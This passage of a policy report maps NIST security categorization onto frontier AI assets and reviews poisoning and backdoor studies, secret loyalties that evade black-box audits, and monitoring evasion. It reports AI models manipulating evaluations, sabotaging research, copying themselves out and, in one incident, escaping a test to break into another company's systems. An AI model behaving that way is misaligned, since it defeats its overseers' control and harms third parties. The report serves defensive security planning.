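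| Monitoring system | **Moderate:** people who knew what it looks for could avoid it | **High:** someone could make it ignore chosen accounts | **High:** customers could get help with a weapon while nobody was watching |

The confidentiality of the algorithmic insights is the hardest to rate. If a hostile state already had the chips and engineers and lacked only these techniques to build an equally dangerous model, the rating should be high.

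The monitoring system's availability rating is high because the model would keep answering if monitoring failed. If the service shut down automatically instead, as OpenAI's leading research models do when Control Room fails, the rating could fall to moderate. Customers would have more outages, but no one could use a monitoring failure to get the model's help building a weapon.

Integrity is rated high for four of the five assets in the table, and confidentiality and availability for one each. Most company frameworks concentrate on the confidentiality of the weights, which accounts for one of the six high ratings.

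### The evidence on poisoning

The integrity ratings measure the harm that tampering would do, regardless of how likely it is. How much to spend on preventing it also depends on how easily someone could do it. The best-known evidence of how easy tampering is comes from the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

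*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. If so, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more data. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into each model's data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

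The malicious documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

The result suggests that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker needs about the same number of documents and has more places to put them. In a smaller experiment on fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

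The study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance, and a more harmful behavior might take more documents to teach. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. In a separate test, models learned to switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened that backdoor.

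Later work addressed some of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in models that use tools, and it survived several stages of clean training. The backdoor was stronger in larger models, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor was much weaker at small doses of poison. Ordinary ability tests did not detect it.

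Later training on clean data does sometimes help. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and later training on clean examples of preferred answers switched it off. But the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarizes a study in which three of four kinds of attack planted in the initial training data survived later training. The studies poisoned models at different stages and trained in different behaviors, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Even with all of these results, a developer could not count on later training to clean up a poisoned model.

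### Hidden loyalties

Most of these experiments used a fixed trigger and a simple response. A secret loyalty is harder to find. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

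In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a narrow secret loyalty into open-weight models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models favored one politician in rare circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors who could only talk to the models did not find the loyalty unless they already knew which politician the models favored, and even then they usually missed it.

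Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had an AI model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each was. When about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations was a poisoned one, which is enough to start an investigation. This is encouraging for a developer that controls its data, but 3 percent is far more than an outsider could normally add to a leading model's training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to disguise poisoned examples.

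The likely attackers also differ from those who steal weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model, and think criminal gangs have little reason to try because theft and extortion pay better. Insiders are a particular concern because later training usually relies on private data that outsiders cannot reach. Banerjee and Aarne count chief executives as insiders, since senior people can often override security rules. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends strict limits on access to the training pipeline, including for executives.

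RAND's ranking of attackers by their resources does not work well for poisoning. One person poisoned DeepSeek R1 from outside, while a well-funded gang with much better tools might never try. Banerjee and Aarne note that nobody has written security levels for integrity to match RAND's levels for theft.

### Combining the ratings

The developer could turn the 15 ratings into controls in three ways:

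- **High-water mark.** It treats the five assets as one system and gives everything the controls for a high rating on all three objectives.
- **Separate ratings.** It looks up each asset's three ratings in a table like the one for national security systems, which assigns controls by objective.
- **One level for weight theft.** It picks a RAND security level for the weights. If the model has already accelerated the developer's research substantially, Google DeepMind's table suggests roughly SL3.

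To keep the comparison fair, the first two columns below both use the national security table.

| Control | High-water mark | Separate ratings | SL3 for weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing unauthorized removal of data | All five assets | All five assets | Weights, including software that limits copying |
| Penetration testing | All five assets | All except insights | Outside reviews of security |
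| Two-person approval | For actions on audit information, all five assets | For actions on audit information, all except insights | For sensitive actions involving the weights |
| Review of system changes | Monthly for all five | Monthly, but yearly for insights | Frequent comparison with a trusted copy |
| Alternate processing site | All five assets | All except insights | Outside the scale's scope |
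| Alternate power supply and separate backup telecommunications provider | All five assets | Monitoring system only | Outside the scale's scope |
| Two independent layers of security | Not required | Not required | Weights |

Rating the three objectives separately removes surprisingly few entries from the national security table, as it did for the military weather system. The weights, pipeline, service and monitoring system are all rated at least as high as the weather system on every objective, so none of them can drop more than 26 of the table's 573 entries. The algorithmic insights drop more, between 45 and 216.

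A single level for weight theft changes much more, adding protection for the weights that the other two methods lack. But it sets no requirements for keeping the monitoring system running, and it covers the pipeline and the service mainly where they handle the weights. A developer could fully meet SL3 and still have no controls chosen to match five of the six high ratings, although some SL3 measures would also help against tampering with the weights.

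None of the three methods is enough to protect the training data. A control that detects changes to a file will not catch a document that was already malicious when the developer downloaded it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest measures for this problem, including recording where all training data came from and filtering it for poisoned documents. They also want developers to sign each saved copy of a model cryptographically and check the signature at every stage of development. That would reveal whether an intruder had swapped the weights for a poisoned set, but it would not help if the data had been poisoned from the start.

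### When the high-water mark helps

NIST's main argument for the high-water mark, that one kind of loss usually leads to others, applies well to the training pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which foreign agents steal engineers' passwords and study how a company filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with malicious text designed to get past the filters, so the loss of confidentiality leads to a loss of integrity.

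In the example, the pipeline is rated only moderate for confidentiality, which looks too low given that attack. The high-water mark would correct this automatically, but with separate ratings someone would have to notice the connection and raise the confidentiality rating.

The high-water mark also makes sense for assets that share servers and administrators, because one stolen administrator account could expose the service, the weights and the monitoring at once.

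Holding every asset to the strictest rating that any of them needs wastes effort when the assets can be separated. Research notes do not need an alternate power supply just because the monitoring system does. The greater harm may be slower research, if the developer kept every experiment as secret as the model weights. An agency would normally avoid this by treating the notes as a separate system, and a developer could do the same.

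For this model, it would be sensible to rate the five assets separately, then apply the high-water mark to the weights, service and monitoring system wherever they share infrastructure. Separate ratings would reduce the required controls only modestly. They are more useful for finding gaps, because four high ratings for integrity are hard to overlook when choosing what to fund.

### Publishing the weights

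If the developer publishes the weights, their confidentiality rating becomes "not applicable". Their integrity rating stays high because people may use the model in hospitals, software or research, where a tampered copy could do serious harm.

Publishing a model can do harm even though its confidentiality is then rated "not applicable." If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its release could be the worst event in the example, because nobody could undo it. The developer should therefore decide whether to publish before making the new rating, based on what the model can do and how much risk is acceptable. Someone who saw only the new rating would see a model that needed less protection.

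Publication also changes some of the other ratings:

| Asset | Before release (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | After release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High, high, moderate | Not applicable, high, low | Anyone can have a copy, and many people will keep one |
| Monitoring system | Moderate, high, high | Moderate, moderate, moderate | A determined person can avoid monitoring by running the model privately |
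| Model service | Moderate, high, moderate | No change | Customers still depend on it and trust it with private information |

The monitoring system still has some value because many novices lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves. The ratings for the pipeline and insights stay the same, although outsiders may work out some techniques from the published weights.

RAND's scale would not apply to the published weights, because anyone could download them without stealing them. The EU Code's main security commitment would also end. Integrity would still matter, because strangers would be running the model on their own computers with no easy way to tell a genuine copy from an altered one.

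The main control is a cryptographic signature. The developer signs the files with a secret key, and anyone who downloads them can check that they have not changed since. The key needs strong confidentiality even though the weights need none, because a thief could use it to sign a poisoned copy. NIST requires every system to rate at least low for confidentiality, which allows for this kind of secret, but low is too weak for a key that so many people rely on. The developer should keep the key in a separate system with a high rating, so that the public download site does not need strict secrecy.

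Under the high-water mark, the download site would need a full set of confidentiality controls solely because of its integrity rating, even though anyone can read its files. This is the example's clearest reason to keep the ratings separate.

A valid signature proves only that a copy matches what the developer released. If someone poisoned the training data or planted a secret loyalty before release, every genuine copy would be affected. Downloaders can study the weights directly, which may reveal more than conversing with the model, but they usually cannot inspect the training data, where Lamerton and Roger had the most success. The developer would have to check that data before signing.

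## Adjusting a baseline: tailoring, overlays and exceptions

A federal agency that ran the download site could drop some of those confidentiality controls by tailoring its baseline. Organizations that run the same kind of system can share one set of adjustments, called an overlay. NIST and the SL5 Task Force are writing overlays for AI. AI companies also adjust their own requirements, under looser rules.

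### Tailoring step by step

A federal agency running the emergency-call model would rate it high for integrity and availability. The agency might rate it moderate for confidentiality because callers give private medical details. The system would start with the high baseline.

The agency first looks for common controls, such as guards or backup power, that the system can inherit from its data center. The system's owner still has to check that these controls are strong enough for this system, since the data center's operator may have chosen them for less important systems.

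The agency then does scoping, which means deciding where each control applies. Rules about wireless networks don't apply to a system that has none, and logging rules apply only to the parts that can keep logs. An agency may also drop a control that would interfere with its work or endanger people. It should not drop a control that the law requires, and NIST notes that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, can forbid changes to particular controls.

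When a control doesn't suit a system that still needs the protection, an agency can use a substitute, called a compensating control. For example, an automatic screen lock could delay a dispatcher in the middle of a call. For some real-time work, NIST suggests extra physical security instead, to keep strangers away from the screen. The agency must explain why it could not use the original control and how the substitute meets the same need, then assess and accept the remaining risk. It should look for a substitute in NIST's catalog first, and it may need more than one.

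Many controls also contain blanks for the agency to fill in. SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires the agency to test its defenses but lets it decide how often. The chosen value becomes part of the control. An agency could make a control ineffective without removing it, for example by scheduling a test every ten years, so an auditor has to check the values as well as the list of controls.

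Finally, the agency adds controls for dangers the baseline leaves out, such as insiders. It might require two people to approve changes to the model, which none of NIST's three baselines requires. It can also add technical detail to a control for the engineers, as long as this doesn't change the control's purpose.

### Controls that serve one objective

The high-water mark gives the emergency-call system strict confidentiality controls even though its confidentiality rating is only moderate. NIST lets the agency undo part of this. A control that supports only one or two security objectives can drop to the baseline for those objectives' own ratings. If S(x) is the set of objectives that control x supports, the lowest baseline the agency can use for that control is:

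level(x) = max(rating of each objective in S(x))

If the lower baseline doesn't include the control, the agency can modify it or leave it out. NIST attaches three conditions:

- The change must reflect the system's ratings before the agency applied the high-water mark.
- A risk assessment must support it.
- It must not weaken protection for security-relevant information in the system.

Under the third condition, if the download site's owner kept the signing key there, the site's low confidentiality rating would not justify weaker protection for the key.

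In NIST's example, a system is rated moderate for confidentiality or integrity but low for availability. The agency may be able to skip CP-2(1), which covers coordinating its contingency plan with related plans, because this control supports only availability and is in the moderate baseline but not the low one.

NIST lists 56 controls and enhancements that an agency might downgrade this way. Of these, 10 support only confidentiality, 7 only integrity and 39 only availability. Even if all 56 were in the high baseline, they would make up only 15 percent of it. The rule mostly helps systems that can tolerate an outage. The download site could drop at most 10 entries for confidentiality, and the emergency-call system could drop fewer because its confidentiality rating is moderate.

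The list includes all four controls that the military weather system did not need under the CNSS table, such as the alternate power supply. A civilian agency could therefore omit those four too, despite the high-water mark, but it would have to justify doing so itself.

### Approval and unmet controls

The agency records its tailoring decisions in the system's security plan, and responsible officials approve them when they approve the plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) lists tailoring and plan approval as separate tasks. After tailoring and before approval, staff document how they will put the controls in place and monitor the system.

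Staff list controls that the agency still needs but has not installed, unlike those it has tailored out, in a plan of action and milestones, which sets out what they will fix and when. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a senior official receives this plan along with the security plan and the assessors' reports, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and approves or refuses the system. The official can let a system run with known gaps but is then accountable for that decision. If an agency cannot properly protect a system, OMB's policy requires it to give the system high priority for upgrade, replacement or retirement, according to *Agency IT Authorities OMB Guidance*.

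The official who authorizes a system cannot also be its owner, according to *800-137*, a set of notes on NIST's process. This separates the person who wants the system running from the person who accepts its risk, but both may work for the same agency. Outside scrutiny usually comes later, from auditors such as GAO. Approval can also fail, as it did at OPM.

### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay applies the same kinds of adjustment to a whole class of systems. It can add or remove controls, set values that the controls leave open, and explain how a general control applies to a particular technology. NIST suggests that the writers justify their choices and state how long the overlay will stay in effect. It also warns that several very different overlays on one topic could do more harm than good.

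In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's web page, they will protect confidentiality, integrity and availability in five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
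- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The overlays will cover parts of AI systems that NIST's general baselines do not single out, including training data, test data and model weights. The use case for AI developers is the most relevant to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. For this use case, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes linking the security catalog to two other NIST documents, one on secure software development and one on managing the misuse of powerful models. This could connect a capability that a developer finds in testing to named security controls, which most company frameworks do only loosely.

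Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI and asked for comments by 13 February. That outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), describes two planned publications, one on the general method and one on predictive AI. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, listed no public draft of any overlay.

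The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a September order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems in the October update. The five use cases stayed the same and still include predictive systems, which can be as ordinary as a program that flags suspicious payments.

### The SL5 Standard

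The SL5 Task Force, an outside group, has published a more detailed overlay for AI developers. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the group as a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, adapts 43 entries from 10 families of NIST's catalog with the goal of reaching SL5, RAND's highest security level.

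For each control, the Task Force copies NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI, so a security team that knows the catalog can see what is new. Many of the chosen controls go beyond the federal baselines. Of the four access control entries, for example, only one is in any of NIST's three baselines.

This version is a partial overlay. The complete overlay will build on the Defense Department's cloud Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP High and the CNSS instruction. The Task Force cites the outdated 2014 edition of that instruction.

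The Task Force began with measures that take years to prepare, because it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company can tighten a password rule in a day, but it has to plan radio shielding before it builds a data center. Decisions about chips come even earlier, because developers must ask manufacturers for features such as isolated memory and tamper protection before the design is final. Nobody can add these features to a finished chip.

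Starting early keeps the option of SL5 open, but it means spending money before the requirements are settled. The Task Force does not yet know whether suitable chips will be available in time, or how much shielding each rack of computers needs. A developer that builds now could pay for protection that proves excessive or too weak.

Two of the controls show how the overlay works:

| Control | NIST's requirement | The Task Force's addition | Left to the developer |
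|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, AC-3(2) | Two authorized people approve certain actions | For work on model weights, at least one must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff | Which actions need approval |
| Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Stop data from leaving, and test the defenses | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights | The speed limit, and how often to test |

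The speed limit is meant to work even if nobody notices the thief. It depends on the weights being much larger than the output the developer needs to send. Where that isn't true, the Task Force requires other controls. It also suggests ways to send less, such as stripping the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the network. The abandoned US export rule set a six-month test for its own limit. The Task Force lists the right speed as an open question, so a developer could install the hardware and still choose a limit that lets the weights out in a week.

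The overlay also covers poisoned training data, which the ordinary baselines handle badly. The Task Force treats such data as malicious code, so staff must hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening. They also record which version of the screening software checked each item, so they can recheck it when the software improves. The Task Force admits that the best existing defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". A developer could comply fully and still miss a well-disguised poisoned document, but it would at least have a control aimed at the problem.

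Other rules depend on where code runs. On the isolated network that holds the weights, code needs a cryptographic signature to run, and only code that has passed testing gets one. Elsewhere, models can run experiments without a full human review, but only in confined environments with few privileges. This tailors the controls to the setting, much like OpenAI's rules for workloads, and spares researchers the strictest controls where no weights are at risk.

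### Who approves an exception

Federal agencies and AI companies both make exceptions. They differ in what they record and who can examine it:

| Adjustment | Is it written down? | Who approves it? | Does anything replace what was dropped? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency removes a baseline control | Yes, with reasons, in the security plan | A responsible official | Yes, if the system still needs the protection | Government auditors can |
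| A developer replaces a measure in the EU Code | Yes, with reasons, in its Model Report | No outside approval in advance | Yes, a measure that meets the same objective | The AI Office can |
| Google DeepMind accepts security below its recommended level | No stated requirement | Not stated | Not required | Only from what the company publishes |
| Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 in 2025 | Yes, in a public change log | The company | Partly, because they still needed a second person's approval to reach the weights | Anyone can read the change but not test the defenses |
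| OpenAI paused only some work on Astra | Yes, in public announcements | The chief executive or a designee has the final say | Yes, stricter isolation and monitoring | Outsiders cannot see which work continued |

The EU Code comes closest to federal tailoring because it has a written default, and a developer that departs from that default must explain why to a regulator. Google DeepMind's exceptions are least like federal tailoring, because the company could in principle use one without leaving any public record.

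Anthropic and OpenAI are more open with the public about changes to their baselines than federal agencies are. Agencies do not normally publish their security plans, because publishing them would help attackers, so the public can learn more about Anthropic's insider exclusion than about most changes to a federal baseline. But the changes both companies disclosed were to general rules. An outsider cannot find out how many individual exceptions Anthropic allowed to its ASL-3 controls, whereas an inspector general can ask for an agency's full list of exceptions and compare it with the baseline.

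A compensating measure also needs to address the same danger as the one it replaces. OpenAI's stricter isolation did so for a model that might attack other systems during research. But a stronger filter on customers' questions would not compensate for weaker protection of the weights, because a thief would bypass it. NIST requires an explanation of how a substitute meets the original need, and a competent reader of that explanation would catch this mistake.

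### Fixed lists and open standards

Critics can point out that a fixed list preserves its writers' judgments. NIST's 2020 baselines, for instance, leave out exfiltration prevention. NIST puts proposed changes through public review, which makes the baselines stable but slow to change. Fourteen months after its concept paper, NIST had not released a public draft of an AI overlay. OpenAI, by comparison, announced detailed workload rules 11 days after disclosing that Astra might have reached Critical.

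Working from a list of controls can also encourage box-ticking. Assessors have traditionally marked each control as passed or failed, although NIST acknowledges that one failure may not matter much if other controls do the same job. It recommends that organizations also group controls by purpose. For instance, secure remote login might depend on five controls. The official who authorizes the system should care less about the five separate marks than about whether intruders can log in. An assessor who only counts marks could also pass a system with a serious weakness that no listed control addresses.

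An open standard is risky because the developer judges its own work, often when a strict answer would delay a product. The developer can decide in good faith that its defenses are adequate and still be wrong. It can also gradually lower its idea of "adequate" without any single decision necessarily looking like an exception. With a baseline, each omission is visible to anyone with access to the plan.

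Tailoring addresses much of the complaint that baselines are rigid, because an agency can replace a poor control as soon as it can defend the change. But it doesn't ensure that the person who approves the change is independent or competent. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has the same weakness, despite its detailed list of controls. The Task Force bases its facility rules on those for buildings that hold highly classified information, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the result. It lists as an open question whether private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification.

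## Where the comparison with federal systems breaks down

Better approval rules would still leave six objections to using the federal scheme for AI models. One concerns the top of the impact scale and another concerns skilled attackers, and federal bodies have already done much of the work needed to answer both. The other four are harder to answer because a model is unlike a set of records and AI companies are unlike government agencies.

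### The scale stops at "high"

A single death is enough for NIST's highest rating. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers as extreme as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. A developer that used NIST's definitions would have to give a single death and a global catastrophe the same rating. Almost any leading model could contribute to someone's death if a thief ran it without safeguards, so almost every leading model's weights would be rated high for confidentiality. The rating would then not serve the main purpose of a capability threshold, which is to show which weights need the strongest protection.

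The ratings would still help a developer compare its own assets, since only six of the 15 in the worked example were high.

Agencies have had the same problem with their most valuable systems. Besides the optional sub-levels that NIST allows, the government has a program for "high value assets", the systems it considers most critical. The *High Value Asset Control Overlay*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was a set of extra protections for these systems. CISA counted 97 controls in the overlay, of which 62 were already in the high baseline and 35 were in neither the moderate nor the high baseline. An agency could therefore protect a few systems beyond "high" without changing the impact scale.

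A developer could also add levels to the scale. OpenAI has published two definitions of severe harm, one starting at more than 50 deaths and the other at thousands, and either figure could mark the start of a new level. Each new level would need stricter controls, because adding a level with the same baseline would change nothing.

With more levels, an error in estimating harm would also be more likely to put a model in the wrong level. If one boundary were at 50 deaths, an estimate of 20 would put the model in the wrong level if the true figure were 200, and estimates for biological attacks can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The federal scale can be extended to meet the objection that it has too few levels, but a developer should probably add only one or two.

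### Impact does not identify the attacker

A hospital's scheduling system and a leading model's weights could both be rated high impact, so both would start from the same baseline under the civilian scheme. Yet a criminal gang might attack the hospital for a ransom, while a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal the weights.

NIST lists the situations it did not design its baselines to address. Besides insiders and advanced persistent threats, these situations include classified information, information that needs special protection under a law or policy, and systems that exchange data across networks with different security rules. An organization in any of them will probably need more controls.

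NIST's baselines leave defense against the most capable attackers to each agency's tailoring, even though NIST presented the baselines as a response to a warning about such attackers. The warning came in 2017 from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board concluded that threats to critical infrastructure were growing faster than the country could fix its weaknesses, and it expected the United States to depend heavily on deterrence against the most capable attackers for at least a decade. A developer that adopted the high baseline unchanged would therefore have little reason to think it could stop such attackers.

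NIST has a separate publication for these attackers, SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. It covers controlled unclassified information held by contractors and other outside organizations when that information relates to a critical program or a high value asset. Ross and Pillitteri (2025) drafted a new edition, and the final version (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026.

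A contractor must first meet NIST's ordinary rules for this kind of information, which RAND includes in SL3. The enhanced requirements then assume that a skilled attacker may get in anyway. In the draft, Ross and Pillitteri describe three aims:

- **Penetration-resistant architecture** gives an attacker fewer ways to break in and stay.
- **Damage-limiting operations** help staff detect a successful break-in and contain it, and limit the effects of break-ins they miss.
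- **Cyber resiliency** lets an organization keep working during an attack and recover afterward.

The measures include requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, isolating networks, regularly restoring systems to a known state, and setting up decoys, which are systems that exist only to attract attackers. A decoy lets staff study an intruder and wastes the intruder's time. An AI developer could, for example, leave a worthless set of weights where an intruder would find it.

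The new edition also has requirements for integrity and availability, so it covers more kinds of loss than RAND's scale. But NIST does not explain which threats justify which requirements. Each agency chooses the requirements it needs and writes them into a contract, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to choose all of them. A company that trains a model for its own business would normally have no such contract covering the weights.

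Estimating impact separately from threat can be useful because a developer can then update its view of the attackers without reconsidering the harm. For example, AI has made hacking cheaper since RAND defined its attacker classes, but that has not changed the harm a given theft would do.

The scheme therefore needs a second input more than it needs a new definition of impact:

required controls = f(impact level, strongest likely attacker)

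CNSS partly accounts for attackers by assuming insiders and persistent intruders for every national security system, and RAND has ranked attackers. Nobody has published a table that lists the controls for each combination of impact level and attacker. Anyone using such a table would still have to decide which attackers were likely, and a developer that wanted cheaper security could decide that states were not interested. The Google DeepMind table shows how debatable such judgments can be, but writing them down separately would at least let reviewers challenge them.

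### Nobody knows exactly what a model can do

An agency can find out what its personnel records contain by reading them, but a developer cannot read a model's weights in the same way and has to estimate what the model can do by testing it. The estimate can go out of date even if the weights stay the same, because someone may find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to better tools.

Developers know about this problem. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the tools and extra computing power that people are likely to use with them. It warns that others may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than it does when assessing the risk. For AI research, however, it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself, so it also uses evidence about its own progress.

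The first version of Anthropic's policy tried to allow for later improvements by requiring a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the abilities that would require more protection. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because testing was not mature enough to support a precise one. It also changed the triggers for a full assessment to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, or six months of improvements made after a model's main training, up from three months.

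A fixed schedule can become too slow if progress speeds up. In an illustration of normal progress, Anthropic used a ninefold annual increase in effective computing power. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes:

12 × log 4 / log 9 ≈ 7.6 months

If the pace of progress doubled, so that the annual increase was 81-fold, a fourfold increase would take about 3.8 months. A company that tested only twice a year would then miss the point at which its own rule called for a new assessment. It makes more sense to repeat a rating after a certain amount of improvement than after a certain number of months.

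Models may also interfere with the evidence used to assess them. Anthropic expects that they may become better at detecting tests and manipulating the results. If AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they could distort the analysis. A federal agency might misread the records it is categorizing, but the records do not change in response to the assessment.

Federal ratings are also uncertain. An agency may know exactly what a file contains but not what someone could do with it, since better software can find patterns in old data. The owner of the compliance tracker changed half the recommended ratings to account for how people could use the information. The difference between a record and a model is therefore partly one of degree, though still large.

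The greatest difficulty comes with theft. A developer that discovers a new danger can restrict its own copy of a model, but not a stolen copy. The confidentiality rating should therefore depend on the most the model might do while a thief could still make use of it. If A(t) is the model's ability with the best tools available at time t, and T is the end of that period, then:

ability to protect against = max A(t), for t from 0 to T

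Nobody can measure this maximum in advance. A developer can leave a margin and record each test's date, the tools used and the remaining doubts. The developer can also treat a model as dangerous until it can rule the danger out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. The federal scheme could adopt all of these rules, but they would overprotect some models, and the ratings would still depend on the quality of the tests.

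### Harm without a breach

An AI model could cause severe harm without any obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A paying customer might ask a model for help with a weapon and get it, even though nobody has stolen the model, altered it or cut off access to it. A model might also sabotage its developer's work because of goals it picked up during ordinary training.

Misuse only partly fits into the federal scheme as a failure of access control. NIST's description of security includes protection against unauthorized use, and a developer can forbid weapons work in its terms of service. This justifies measures such as checking customers' identities and monitoring accounts. But ordinary access control decides who may use a system, and misuse depends on the user's purpose. Two biologists with valid accounts could ask the same question, one to make a vaccine and the other to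 make a weapon. The developer would also still have to decide which security objective to rate, because "unauthorized use" is not one of the three objectives.

Confidentiality could cover some misuse of a model. A developer could treat weapon instructions inside the model as restricted information, so that a jailbreak revealing a secret recipe would be an unauthorized disclosure. This approach works poorly when the model helps someone troubleshoot an experiment using published facts, because none of those facts is secret.

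Integrity has a similar problem. It covers sabotage by a model that an intruder has poisoned, but not sabotage by a model whose approved training went wrong, because nobody made an improper change. A broader definition, under which a system has integrity if it behaves as its makers intended, would make every software bug a security breach.

A more promising approach is to treat the model as an insider. Anthropic plans to search its development records for worrying behavior by insiders, including AI systems. If a model changes code without permission, the code has lost integrity, whatever caused the model to do it. The developer can use familiar controls, such as narrow permissions and a second person's approval.

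Google DeepMind also expects its security measures to help stop a model from copying itself out of the company. It uses RAND's security levels for this, but acknowledges that RAND did not design them for that purpose. At its current misuse thresholds, it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to address misuse by employees. Anthropic recommends much stricter controls for the most advanced models, including controls on the chief executive.

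Treating models as insiders works less well when the damage happens outside the developer's systems. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could describe its loss in federal terms. But a rating of OpenAI's own assets could easily have missed the danger, because a model can attack another company while its own weights remain secret, unaltered and available.

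NIST has already dealt with a similar gap in privacy. An agency can harm people by using accurate, well-protected records for a purpose they never agreed to, so NIST recognizes privacy risks from the processing of personal information as well as from security failures. It has a separate privacy baseline, which includes some controls that generally do not protect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Agencies adjust that baseline after assessing how they use the information.

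NIST even mentions a harm that resembles AI manipulation. It suggests that privacy staff may want to consider how a system affects people's behavior, even when the system's use of their personal information matters less. NIST calls this a risk to individual autonomy.

The federal scheme can handle harm without a breach only by adding something to impact categorization. AI developers could follow this precedent with a separate assessment and baseline for misuse and harmful actions by models. The controls might include misuse classifiers, limits on what a model can do by itself, and tests of whether it deceives its users. Some of these would overlap with security controls, as some privacy controls do. A separate baseline would be clearer than stretching the three security objectives to cover everything, and it would keep a good score for weight security from hiding the fact that a service is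 dangerous.

### Stolen weights lose value but never come back

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, but the theft matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Federal impact levels do not account for a loss that is permanent but matters less over time.

In December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. That puts a rough limit on how long stolen weights give a thief something unavailable elsewhere, provided other developers keep publishing theirs. In the invented example from earlier, a stolen copy added 30 expected deaths a year and the chance of theft was 5 percent. If a comparable open model appeared after *L* months, the expected harm from theft would be:

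0.05 × 30 × L / 12

A six-month lag would give 0.75 expected deaths, compared with 1.5 for a full year. The total danger would probably rise when the open model appeared, because many more people would have access, but the theft would no longer be responsible for most of it.

The calculation is too simple because it treats every month alike. Stolen weights could do the most damage in the first few weeks, before defenders have fixed the flaws that the model can find. If the model speeds up AI research, a thief could also use it to build a better one, and would then keep an advantage after models like the original became common.

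General test scores may also be a poor measure of how far open models lag in dangerous abilities. The developer of an open model can leave dangerous material out of its training data. The model might then match a stolen one at writing software but remain well behind it in biology. An open model might also reach a particular ability much sooner or later than expected from the average lag.

Federal systems can also suffer permanent losses. The people whose fingerprints were stolen from OPM cannot get new ones, and those records may be useful to a foreign intelligence service for decades. NIST wrote its baselines on the assumption that information stays useful for a relatively long time, with days and weeks as examples, and an agency can adjust them if its information does not last. By that standard, weights that keep their special value for a few months are long-lived.

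A review date would answer much of this objection. The developer would keep the confidentiality rating high until someone published a comparable model, then test that model for the same dangerous ability and lower the rating if the model had it. It should not lower the rating just because it expects a rival to catch up soon. Keeping strong protection for too long wastes some money, but the developer may never be able to undo the result of dropping it too early.

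Only the confidentiality rating should fall in this way, since tampering would still do as much harm.

### One careful developer among careless ones

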